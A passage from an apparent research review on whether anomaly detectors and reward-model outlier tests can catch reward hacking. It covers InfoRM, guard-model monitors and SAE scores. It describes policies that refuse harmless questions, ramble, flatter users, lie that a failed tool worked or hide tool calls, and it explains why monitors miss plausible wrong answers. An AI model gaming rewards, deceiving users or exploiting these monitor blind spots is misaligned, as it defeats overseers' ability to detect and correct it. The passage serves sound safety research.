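| Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews of a different length (IMDB) | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 | 1.000 |
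| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Background | 0.866 | 0.618 | 1.000 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 | 0.967 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | The same kind of review, edited to reverse its verdict | Semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 | 0.775 |

Perplexity lost on both semantic pairs and won on 11 of the 12 background pairs. The exception had MNLI as the reference set and RTE as the outliers. Both are collections of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, but RTE uses two labels and MNLI three, so the shift isn't purely one of background. The choice of reference set also matters, since perplexity won by 0.814 to 0.555 with the roles reversed.

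Many of perplexity's successes were of little practical use. A classifier trained on SST-2 film reviews correctly classified 94.4% of Yelp reviews, slightly more than its 93.8% on film reviews. Perplexity still separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.987, so an operator relying on it would have received an alarm for almost every Yelp review, even though accuracy had not dropped.

Perplexity failed to flag repetitive outliers. In one test, the outliers were MNLI examples with the phrase "and true is true" appended five times, and the AUROC fell to 0.196 because repeated phrases are easy for a language model to predict. It fell to 0.045 on contradictions in which the second sentence mostly copied the first but swapped in an antonym. The detector scored nearly all of these contradictions as more normal than ordinary sentence pairs. Padding an answer by repetition is a surface exploit, so a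 perplexity detector can miss even the kind of fault that should be easiest for it to detect.

The edited reviews come closest to a matched control. Annotators reversed the verdict of each film review while changing as little as possible, so length, subject and style stayed almost the same. Perplexity did barely better than guessing. The test is a little unfair to perplexity because the reference set already contained both positive and negative reviews, so a reversed verdict was nothing new. But a plausible wrong argument is hard to detect for the same reason if the language model has seen many like it.

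### New objects and new styles in photographs

Image researchers usually call a background shift a covariate shift. Many of their benchmarks mix it with semantic shift, because the unfamiliar objects come from a different collection whose photographs also look different. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a cleaner test in *ImageNet-OOD*. They used ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the reference set. The outliers were 31,807 photographs in 637 other classes from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K belongs to, so both sets were gathered in the same way. They spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and removed any that people could not reliably tell apart from a reference class, as with violas and violins.

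They then compared these photographs with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in unfamiliar styles such as drawings. To make the comparison fair, they divided each set into 100 groups by distance from the nearest reference photograph, measured by a separate network. At similar distances, recent detectors responded more strongly to familiar objects in a new style than to new objects in a familiar style. The detectors also responded to covariate shift when the underlying network was untrained, with random weights, so at least part of the response didn't depend on anything the network had learned about objects. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but made the picture look more anomalous, lowering its rank by 38.4% under one detector and 39.6% under another.

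### Features that are missing and features that get in the way

Cleaner datasets can expose this problem but don't explain it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the approach itself is flawed. Feature-space distance measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training, but developers want to know whether the input came from a different source than the training data. The distance can be small for an input from a different source, or large for one from the same source.

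Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then used Mahalanobis distance on its features to flag pictures of dogs, which belong to none of those classes, and got an AUROC of 0.537. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because training had never required the network to distinguish them.

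Li and colleagues call this problem indistinguishable features. To measure it in larger networks, they took four ImageNet classifiers and three sets of outliers: ImageNet-OOD, pictures of textures, and photographs of plants and animals. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier on features from both the reference images and the outliers, then tested it on held-out images. This linear classifier, which they call an oracle, has information that no anomaly detector gets. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an error that no feature-based score can remove.

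The other problem, irrelevant features, is the dilution described earlier, where the network's features contain the difference but variation in other directions hides it. To measure this, Li and colleagues computed the principal components of the reference and outlier features together, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and chose the number that gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

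As a made-up example, if Mahalanobis distance scores 0.75, the best choice of components 0.88 and the oracle 0.92, then irrelevant features account for 0.13 of the 0.25 error, indistinguishable features for 0.08, and some other cause for the remaining 0.04. Because the oracle is a supervised probe, this breakdown measures the difference between information that a probe can read and information that makes an example an outlier.

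The better choice of components depends on the outliers, so a developer can't just copy it. For one of the transformers, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD significantly worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. Ren and colleagues designed relative Mahalanobis distance to reduce this kind of noise without using any outliers. It improved detection for the two older convolutional networks, but for the transformers it made little difference or made detection worse.

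Both errors fell slowly as models got larger. Even the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale image data, had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues overstate this result when they call the error irreducible. Their oracle is limited to a flat boundary, while Mahalanobis distance gives a curved one, so a more flexible classifier might find differences that the oracle missed.

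The argument applies less directly to language models. Far more features are useful for predicting all kinds of text than for classifying three objects, so missing features may be a smaller problem. But the large gap between the probe and the unsupervised scores in Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that irrelevant features are still a problem.

Classifier confidence, which did better on Arora and colleagues' semantic pairs, isn't a general solution. Li and colleagues found that low confidence can reflect uncertainty about the label rather than unfamiliarity. An ordinary ImageNet photograph of several objects has more than one correct label, so the classifier's confidence is low. Confidence separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Adding confidence to Mahalanobis distance helped some networks detect textures but didn't clearly help on the other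 two sets of outliers. Yang and colleagues did somewhat better with their CORE score, which combines confidence with the part of the features that the classifier doesn't use. It averaged 0.849 over five combinations of network and reference set, against 0.836 for a variant of Mahalanobis distance that first scales all vectors to the same length.

### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

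A generative model of the reference data seems to avoid these problems, since it estimates how probable an input is and doesn't depend on features learned for some other task. Li and colleagues object that this is still the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an outlier are

p(outlier | x) / p(normal | x) = [p(x | outlier) / p(x | normal)] × [p(outlier) / p(normal)]

A density model fitted to the reference set gives only p(x | normal). The ratio also depends on where outliers tend to fall, and without that information it could take any value.

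They illustrate the point with normal data from a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model of the normal data is centred on 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, although outliers are far more common at 2. Its AUROC is about 0.855. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it a terrible description of the normal data, but the model then ranks every point by how far right it lies. This is the best possible ranking here, and it raises the AUROC to about 0.921.

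Density also depends on the choice of coordinates. Stretching part of the space lowers the density of everything in it, so a point can look more anomalous without any change in the data. Stretching doesn't affect the ratio of the two densities, because it changes both by the same factor.

The same conflict appeared in real features. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to a standard network's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. At each step, the model fitted the reference data worse but detected outliers better. They also trained normalizing flows of several sizes on photographs of celebrity faces and used them to detect the small everyday photographs in CIFAR-10. Flows that assigned higher probability to the faces weren't consistently better at detecting the CIFAR-10 photographs, and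 a modern diffusion model did very badly at the same task.

Low density is still the right signal if outliers are spread evenly over the space, because p(x | outlier) is then constant. Every unsupervised score implicitly makes some assumption about how outliers are distributed. For reward exploits, an even spread is doubtful, because training pushes a model towards answers that a grader accepts, and those will often lie close to good answers.

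### Sparse autoencoders on new and altered images

We might expect scores based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do better with content, since many SAE units respond to a recognisable concept. In the vision-transformer tests by Karmacharya and colleagues, the SAE score beat Mahalanobis distance on unfamiliar content on average across eight datasets, but some of those datasets look nothing like ImageNet.

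| Outliers | SAE score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Similar ImageNet classes (SSB-Hard) | 0.726 | 0.713 |
| Photographs of new classes (NINCO) | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 0.929 | 0.923 |
| Textures | 0.953 | 0.893 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| Small grey pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.982 | 0.934 |
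| Chest X-rays | 0.981 | 0.926 |

The SAE score gained at most 0.013 on the four sets of ordinary photographs, and between 0.048 and 0.060 on the other four, which also differ from ImageNet in appearance. Nearly all of its advantage therefore came from outliers that a person could spot without recognising the object. On SSB-Hard, the hardest set, the SAE score was 0.643 with a convolutional network, and Mahalanobis distance was 0.469, which is worse than guessing.

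The layer also matters. Textures and artificially corrupted photographs stood out most in the earlier layers, while NINCO's new classes stood out most in the last one. But ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, was also easiest to detect in the last layer, so a developer who monitored only late layers to avoid false alarms about style would still get some.

### New topics in language-model activations

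The strongest evidence that these scores react to content comes from language models. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tried to detect requests outside an assistant's intended subject, using only examples from within it. They ran each text through Google's 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and passed the activations at every layer through an existing SAE. At each layer, they averaged each SAE unit's activation over the whole text, dropped units that were active in too much general text, and kept the ten strongest.

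Their score looks at how these units change from one layer to the next. From the reference texts, they counted how often unit i in one layer occurred together with unit j in the following layer, and turned the counts into probabilities:

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

C(i, j) is the number of reference texts with both units, N(i) is the total of those counts for unit i, and D is the number of SAE units. The small constant α gives pairs that never occurred a nonzero probability. The anomaly score is the average of −log p(j | i) over all pairs of strong units in neighbouring layers, so it rises when a text activates unfamiliar sequences of concepts.

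For comparison, Shaheen and Mendelson used a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a text is under the original model and under a copy fine-tuned on the reference texts. The table gives AUROCs.

| Test | SAE score, 2B | SAE score, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts against film reviews | 0.917 | 0.954 | 0.998 |
| One news topic against the others (four versions) | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.90 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
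| Music, book and film requests against weather and restaurant requests | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 |
| 150 known kinds of request against anything else (CLINC150) | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 |

The likelihood ratio was almost perfect when subject and style both changed, but much weaker when only the news topic changed. The SAE score did far better on news topics, reaching 0.98 in one version. Because all the articles came from the same collection and had a similar style, this is good evidence that an unsupervised score on a language model's internal features can respond to content.

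The errors also suggest that the score followed an article's subject more closely than the dataset's labels did. With business news as the reference set, the technology articles that looked most normal were mainly about money, such as a report of Intel's profits. With technology as the reference set, the business articles that passed as normal were often about software or telephone networks.

But subjects have their own vocabulary. An article about profits contains "profit", "sales" and "quarterly", so a detector can identify the topic from such words without representing the article's meaning. A simple classifier that Arora and colleagues trained only on word counts and labels separated familiar from unfamiliar classes of Wikipedia article with an AUROC of 0.996. Shaheen and Mendelson's results therefore show that new topics are outliers in the SAE features, but not that detecting them requires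 access to the model's internals.

The scores did worse on finer distinctions. On CLINC150, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar requests would also have flagged 83% of the familiar ones with the smaller model and 48% with the larger. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that many different requests activate the same few SAE units, so the units are too coarse to tell them apart. Plain Mahalanobis distance did well on a CLINC benchmark after Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the known requests, so the task is possible.

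Shaheen and Mendelson also tried raw activations in place of SAE units on the news topics, with a different model of the layer sequence. The AUROC was 0.753, compared with 0.912 for SAE units with the same sequence model. This is weaker evidence against raw activations than it looks, because they recorded only which 32 activations were strongest, not their values, while a Mahalanobis detector would have used the values of all the activations.

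### From new topics to reward exploits

Whether a feature counts as semantic depends on the label. A news classifier sorts articles by topic, so a new topic is a semantic shift. An exploit detector has to separate exploits from honest answers, which can be about anything, so topic is a background feature. The AUROC of 0.98 that was a success on news articles would here mean that an honest answer on a new topic looked more suspicious than an honest answer on a familiar topic 98% of the time.

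A wrong argument usually shares its subject and most of its vocabulary with a correct one, so it lacks the differences that made the new topics easy to find. Its error may be in a single line. The edited film reviews are closer to this case than the news articles are, and perplexity scored 0.535 on them. But the edited reviews don't contain errors, and perplexity isn't a score on activations. The benchmarks make it unlikely that the ability to catch new topics is enough for a detector to catch wrong arguments, but they don't test whether detectors can catch wrong arguments.

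In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) study behaviour closer to what developers worry about. They trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour. They then added an anomaly score to the guard model's output and measured how many of the unfamiliar failures the combined monitor caught. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table shows the share caught for four of the seven kinds, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

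| Failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Hiding tool calls from the user | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

The anomaly scores were never used alone, so only the changes from the first column show their effect. Perplexity helped most with sycophancy, and a token-by-token analysis showed that this was because many of the surprising tokens were flattering words. The sycophantic replies in this test praise the user lavishly, so they have a surface fault as well as a semantic one.

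The lies about tools are nearly all semantic. In one example, a user asks for a music playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready, which would be honest if the tool had worked. Feng and colleagues found that only a few tokens in such conversations were surprising, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted them. Mahalanobis distance did a little better, but the monitor still missed more than 97% of the lies.

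That monitor was extremely sensitive to a change of language. It flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had machine-translated into Swahili. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the false alarm rate to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught 44.8% of failures on average, the same as before. Such a small fix was enough because the developers knew which harmless difference had caused the alarms.

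## What kind of reward hacking shows up as outliers in a reward model?

Feng and colleagues' monitor raised false alarms about Swahili because its distances reflected differences unrelated to safety. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model, InfoRM, for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which irrelevant differences are meant to be removed before distance is measured. InfoRM compresses each answer into a short vector that should hold little beyond what predicts human preferences. The paper reports that reward-hacked answers consistently appear as outliers among these vectors. This is the strongest published case for detecting reward hacking by Mahalanobis distance, but the hacking was mostly repetition, needless refusal and rambling.

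### The information bottleneck

A standard reward model computes its score from the language model's last activations, usually several thousand numbers, with a single linear layer. InfoRM adds a narrow stage of 128 or 256 numbers in between. For each of these numbers, an encoder turns the answer x into a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x). The model then draws a random vector

S = m(x) + s(x)ε

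where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and a small network computes the reward from S. The aim of training is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the text, Y records which of two answers people preferred, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours vectors that predict the preference. The second penalises whatever else the vectors reveal about the text, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

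Neither term is easy to compute, so Miao and colleagues train on a bound. For a preferred answer x₁ and a rejected answer x₂ with rewards r, they maximise

log σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)) − β [K(x₁) + K(x₂)]

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. K(x) measures how far the encoder's distribution for x departs from a standard Gaussian (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence). Each number in the vector contributes

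½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

This penalty is zero only when m = 0 and s = 1, which makes the number pure noise, drawn from the same distribution for every answer. Any other values make the penalty positive, so the encoder should use a number only for features that improve its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

Policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than policies trained with a standard reward model, which suggests that InfoRM gave less reward for length alone.

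### From a distance to an alarm

The reference set consists of answers the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate chatbot conversations. These answers can be poor, but the model had not yet had a chance to exploit the reward. Miao and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the InfoRM vectors of these answers, then compute the squared Mahalanobis distance D² from this Gaussian for each answer written during or after reinforcement learning.

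If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian in k dimensions, D² for an ordinary answer follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value, the chance that an ordinary answer would lie at least as far out. The detector flags answers with a p-value below 0.01. With 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for ordinary answers, and the threshold is about 168. The share of flagged answers, called the Mahalanobis outlier proportion (MOP), should be about 1% for ordinary answers.

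Because of the dilution described earlier, an exploit that shifts answers along a single direction would have to move them more than six standard deviations before the detector flagged half of them. A change spread across many directions could trigger the detector with a much smaller shift in each.

Miao and colleagues also use the distance to discourage hacking during training. Their penalty, IBL (information bottleneck latent regularization), replaces the reward r(x) with

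r(x) − γD(x)

where γ sets the penalty's strength. The policy then has to earn enough extra reward to pay for moving away from the reference set.

### The experiments

Miao and colleagues tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's data on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They then generated answers to prompts from 15 datasets and used GPT-4 to judge which answers showed reward hacking.

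In their plots, the hacked answers form a separate group at large Mahalanobis distances, while the other answers written after training mostly overlap with the reference set. This pattern appears across all four models and all 15 datasets. But they show the separation only in histograms and two-dimensional maps, and report no AUROC, precision or recall. So we don't know what share of hacked answers the 1% threshold catches, or what share of its alarms are false.

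When the policy trained against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Because MOP counts outliers, it would almost necessarily rise as outliers appeared in the maps. GPT-4's comparisons with the original model's answers are a better check, and they showed the policy's answers getting worse over the later stages. Stopping Llama 2's training based on MOP gave a better policy than training to the end or using the usual safeguard, a KL penalty that discourages the policy from changing the probabilities it gives to individual tokens.

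The table shows the effect of adding the IBL penalty to InfoRM. GPT-4 compared answers from policies trained with and without the penalty, and each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy with the penalty won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Model | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
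| Mistral 7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 30.7 / 23.5 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 45.4 / 24.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 36.4 / 18.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 25.7 / 21.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 42.2 / 17.1 |

The penalty helped most where Miao and colleagues found the most hacking. Its lead was 1 to 13 percentage points on the first two datasets, which contain mostly ordinary requests, and 15 to 26 points on the last two, which focus on harmful or sensitive requests. The researchers explain that InfoRM alone had already removed the visible hacking on ordinary requests but left some on sensitive ones. In a separate run, they cut the share of harmlessness prompts in training from a half to a third, and the lead on Anthropic-Harmless was only 8.7 points.

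IBL also beat the KL penalty, mainly on ordinary requests. With Llama 2, it won 57.0% of comparisons and lost 13.0% on Anthropic-Helpful, but won only 30.0% and lost 24.2% on Anthropic-Harmless.

MOP rose late in training when β or γ was below 0.1, but stayed low at 0.1 or above. Low MOP under IBL is weak evidence of less hacking, because IBL directly penalises the distance that MOP measures. The win rates are better evidence, although they also came from GPT-4.

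### What counted as hacking

GPT-4 was instructed to count an answer as hacked if it showed any one of three signs. The answer might repeat the same content, refuse a harmless question out of excessive concern about safety, or go far off topic.

The published examples are easy to recognise. A user asks about keeping a chinchilla, and a policy trained with the standard reward model refuses on ethical grounds. Another user wants to put out food for wild deer, and the policy refuses, then repeatedly advises them to seek "help and support". Asked about soil for cactuses, the policy answers well at first but then starts giving instructions for moving a succulent outdoors. It also gives a reasonable answer to a question about odd Christmas traditions, but follows it with a long string of good wishes.

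These are mostly surface exploits, and counting stock or repeated phrases would find many of them. Off-topic answers are a partial exception because a detector has to compare them with the question, but checking for shared vocabulary might catch many of those. Miao and colleagues did not compare Mahalanobis distance with any detector that uses only the text, so their results don't show that finding these exploits required a reward model's internal vectors.

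GPT-4 seems to have applied the guideline accurately. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same labelling method in a related paper, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, and report that people agreed with GPT-4's labels more than 95% of the time. But agreement on whether an answer is repetitive, over-cautious or off-topic isn't evidence about other kinds of hacking.

Two of the 15 datasets would have suited a test of semantic faults. FalseQA contains questions with false premises, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a misconception. GPT-4 used the same guideline for both, so a fluent false answer would have counted as normal.

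One of the paper's examples illustrates the gap. A user asks how people discovered that the Earth is round, and the InfoRM policy answers that the medieval Church believed it was flat. This is a well-known myth, since educated medieval Europeans generally accepted that the Earth was a sphere. The answer also wrongly cites Copernicus's sun-centred system as evidence for a round Earth. The accompanying comment still calls the answer the most comprehensive and informative of the four. The original model's answer contains similar mistakes, so reinforcement learning may not have caused them. But if a policy did learn to please raters by confidently repeating myths, its answers would belong to the "normal" group in the plots.

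### Where the signal lies

In a test with Llama 2 on AlpacaFarm, Miao and colleagues found that only one of three distances, Mahalanobis distance, separated the hacked answers from the ordinary ones. The two groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean (straight-line) distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all answers.

The hacked answers aren't especially far from the mean, but they must differ from it in directions along which the original model's answers barely vary, because Mahalanobis distance magnifies those directions. Perhaps repeated moral advice affects raters' choices, so the bottleneck retains information about it, but the original model rarely gives such advice. Reinforcement learning could then produce a change that is small in absolute terms but very large relative to the variation in the reference set.

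The failure of Euclidean distance is a little surprising, because the indicator in the team's earlier conference paper, *InfoRM* (2024), relied on it. That indicator grouped the trained policy's answers into clusters, measured the Euclidean distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reference answer, and added up the distances, weighted by cluster size. On Anthropic-Helpful, the total jumped between training steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared. Euclidean distance may work better for clusters than for single answers because averaging removes some of the noise, but that is a guess.

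The outlier pattern also depended on the reward model. Miao and colleagues found that answers were more scattered in a standard reward model's vector space, and outliers there did not reliably correspond to hacking. They conclude that the pattern is unique to InfoRM's space and that MOP and IBL apply only there. A developer therefore can't expect the same result from computing Mahalanobis distance in an existing reward model.

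It isn't clear that the information penalty explains the difference. A standard reward model's vectors have many times more dimensions than InfoRM's, which could dilute the shift in hacked answers and hide them even if they shifted in the same way. Reducing the standard vectors to their 128 main components, or training a narrow reward model with β set to zero, would help separate the penalty's effect from that of the number of dimensions. Miao and colleagues report neither comparison. The maps are also imperfect evidence, because t-SNE, the method that produces them, preserves which points are neighbours but can distort the distances between groups.

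### Two footnotes and harmless drift

Two steps that could affect MOP considerably appear only in footnotes. In the first, Miao and colleagues pass the vectors through a "locality-preserving mapping" before running the test, which they say makes hacked answers easier to distinguish. They don't name the mapping there or say which answers they fitted it to. If they used only the reference answers, the mapping is an ordinary part of the detector. If they also used the trained answers, they tested the detector on data used to build it, and a new answer might not separate as well. The mapping could also change the number of dimensions, and therefore the threshold.

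The other footnote describes how they make the reference vectors roughly Gaussian, by discarding reference answers that lie outside an ellipsoid containing most of the probability. This does little harm if the vectors are already close to Gaussian. But suppose 5% of the original model's answers are appropriate refusals of dangerous requests, and they form a small cluster away from the rest. The filter would remove them from the reference set, and the test might then flag every new refusal, including the appropriate ones.

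A simple check would be to compute MOP on fresh answers from the original model and see whether it is near 1%. The low values early in training are somewhat reassuring because the policy has barely changed by then, but we can't infer from them what happens to good answers after the policy has changed a lot.

Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the answers, and even an improvement could move them away from the reference set. Suppose training shifts the average by half a standard deviation along each of 128 directions, without any hacking. Average D² then rises from 128 to 160, and MOP, the share of answers the test flags, rises from 1% to about 33%. A developer watching MOP might stop a successful run.

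Miao and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this worry. In their plots, answers from the trained policies stayed near the reference set when GPT-4 considered them normal. Policies trained with InfoRM and no IBL penalty also improved on ordinary requests while their MOP remained low, so improvement doesn't have to produce outliers. But these policies trained for only one pass over the prompts and wrote at most 512 tokens per answer. A longer run, or one that taught a new skill, could move good answers much further from the reference set.

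### When preferences hide the fault

The best argument for InfoRM is that if a vector contains only what predicts human preference, an answer can be far from the others only in ways that people care about. A policy that drifts towards something people dislike should then stand out, even if nobody anticipated the exploit. This would solve much of the background shift problem that made the scores fail on ordinary benchmarks.

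Miao and colleagues add a theoretical argument for the penalty. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the features in an answer's vector h, and the preference data determine the weights only up to some uncertainty. A cautious developer would train on the lowest reward that is consistent with the data:

estimated reward − c √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

Σ is the covariance of the reference answers, and c grows with the uncertainty. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance from zero, and IBL is the same distance measured from the reference mean. The penalty is therefore large where the reward model has little evidence and its estimate is less reliable.

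The derivation assumes that the preference data and the reference answers come from the same distribution. In these experiments they didn't, because the preferences were about answers that Anthropic had collected, while the reference answers came from models fine-tuned on other conversations. A bigger limitation is that the "true reward" in the argument is what raters prefer. Caution about unfamiliar answers protects against errors caused by too little data, but not against the raters' own errors, however much data there is.

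The bottleneck may even erase such errors from the vectors. Take pairs of answers that differ only in whether an argument is sound, and suppose raters choose the sound one with probability p. By a standard result in information theory, each unit of information that the vector stores about soundness yields at most (2p − 1)² units about the raters' choices. Training charges β for each unit stored, so storing it can pay only if

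(2p − 1)² > β

At the recommended β of 0.1, raters would have to choose the sound argument more than about 66% of the time. If hurried raters choose it 60% of the time, the left side is only 0.04. An ideal bottleneck would then produce the same distribution of vectors for sound and unsound arguments, so they couldn't be told apart by any distance measure. A real network won't be ideal, and unsound arguments may have other features that raters do notice. Still, the training that removes irrelevant differences in length also tends to remove differences that raters usually miss.

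Flattery can escape detection for another reason. If raters prefer a flattering answer to an equally accurate plain one 75% of the time, (2p − 1)² is 0.25, which is large enough for the bottleneck to keep the difference, but it keeps flattery as a sign of a good answer. The original model's answers probably vary in how agreeable they are, so a somewhat more flattering answer isn't unusual. A shift of two standard deviations along one of 128 directions would raise the chance of an alarm from 1% to about 2%. A policy that flattered far more than the original model ever did could still trigger the test, but its flattery would also be obvious in the text. The short reply that wrongly agrees about the year a bridge opened needn't sound more agreeable than an honest reply. If raters didn't check the date, the two might have almost the same vector.

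Published accuracy figures suggest that reward models prefer false answers often enough to matter. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Miao and colleagues' four InfoRM reward models gave the true answer the highest reward only 45% to 55% of the time, though this was better than the standard reward models in every case.

### InfoRM in other hands

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, retrained InfoRM as a baseline for their own method, which divides a reward model's internal vector into one part that determines the reward and another that should carry no information about it. To test whether reward models learn to favour a meaningless phrase, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data.

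When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was preferred about 94% of the time. This made the phrase a strong predictor of preference, and InfoRM's objective doesn't distinguish misleading predictors from genuine ones. Yang and colleagues then tested the reward models on familiar kinds of conversation, adding the phrase to 30% of the preferred answers and 30% of the rejected ones. InfoRM's accuracy was 4.0 points lower than when it was trained on clean data, compared with drops of 11.4 points for a standard reward model and 1.7 for their own method. The bottleneck clearly helped but didn't remove the problem. A stock opening phrase is a surface feature and involves no agreement with a user's mistake, although they describe this as a test of sycophantic bias.

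InfoRM did much worse when Yang and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Training | Familiar benchmarks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard reward model | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 74.0 | 89.6 |

As training went on, the reward that InfoRM predicted diverged sharply from actual accuracy, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. The policy had found wrong answers that InfoRM scored highly. This matters for detection because the clearest outliers in Miao and colleagues' plots came from policies that had exploited a standard reward model, and an exploit of InfoRM itself might look different in InfoRM's own space.

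The test shows that a reward model with an information bottleneck can be severely hacked on a task where the fault is a wrong answer, but it doesn't settle the question. Yang and colleagues did not measure Mahalanobis distances, so MOP might have caught the collapse, and IBL might have prevented it. They were also promoting a rival method and may not have tuned InfoRM as carefully as its developers would have. Low accuracy on final answers also doesn't prove that the policy learned plausible wrong reasoning, because an answer that stops early or uses the wrong format is counted as wrong too.

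### Other internal signals

The energy-loss paper by Miao and colleagues looks for hacking inside the policy instead of the reward model. The energy of an activation vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Energy loss is the energy of the final layer's input minus that of its output, averaged over the tokens in an answer. Energy loss rose throughout reinforcement learning in all the models tested, and it rose more for answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked, so this internal signal increases with training as well as with hacking.

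They turned the signal into a penalty on the change in energy loss from the original model. With Llama 3, the resulting policy beat one trained with InfoRM by 40% to 21% on Anthropic-Helpful and by 48% to 20% on Anthropic-Harmless, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Combining the penalty with InfoRM did better than InfoRM alone. They also showed that the penalty reduced the number of outliers in InfoRM's space, but this check is not fully independent because both methods rely on the same GPT-4 guideline.

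Their explanation of the signal also suggests that it picks up visible faults. They prove that, up to a certain threshold, higher energy loss lowers the upper bound on how much information an answer shares with its prompt. Sharing little information with the prompt fits stock refusals and rambling, which could follow almost any question. It fits sycophancy poorly, because a reply that agrees with a user's mistaken date depends closely on what the user wrote.

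Several proposals look for features associated with hacking instead of measuring distance from a reference set. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) computes a "shortcut" score from a model's internal activations and uses it to weaken the training signal from suspicious coding answers. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward that shaped a model by comparing its answers with those of a baseline model, then estimates how much each feature of that reward contributes to hacking.

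*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the method least like outlier detection. One policy searches for exploits of a fixed reward model, while an auditor learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal vectors. The auditor can then reduce the reward for similar answers in later training. Because it works more like a supervised probe than an anomaly detector, it could find an exploit that Mahalanobis distance scores as normal, if the searching policy had already found a similar one.

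## Do the detectors notice when a model switches to a faulty rule?

The outliers in InfoRM's vector space were mostly answers whose text also looked wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection has the harder aim of flagging outputs that come from an unusual internal process even when they look normal. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed the problem in 2022. For example, a model might answer thousands of checked arithmetic questions by calculating, then answer one by copying from a leaked answer key. The text is the same either way, so a detector could find the copied answer only if the copying changed the model's activations.

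To test a detector on this problem, researchers need a model that switches between processes at known times. They have had to build such models because nobody has a reliable record of when ordinary models switch.

### Models with two rules

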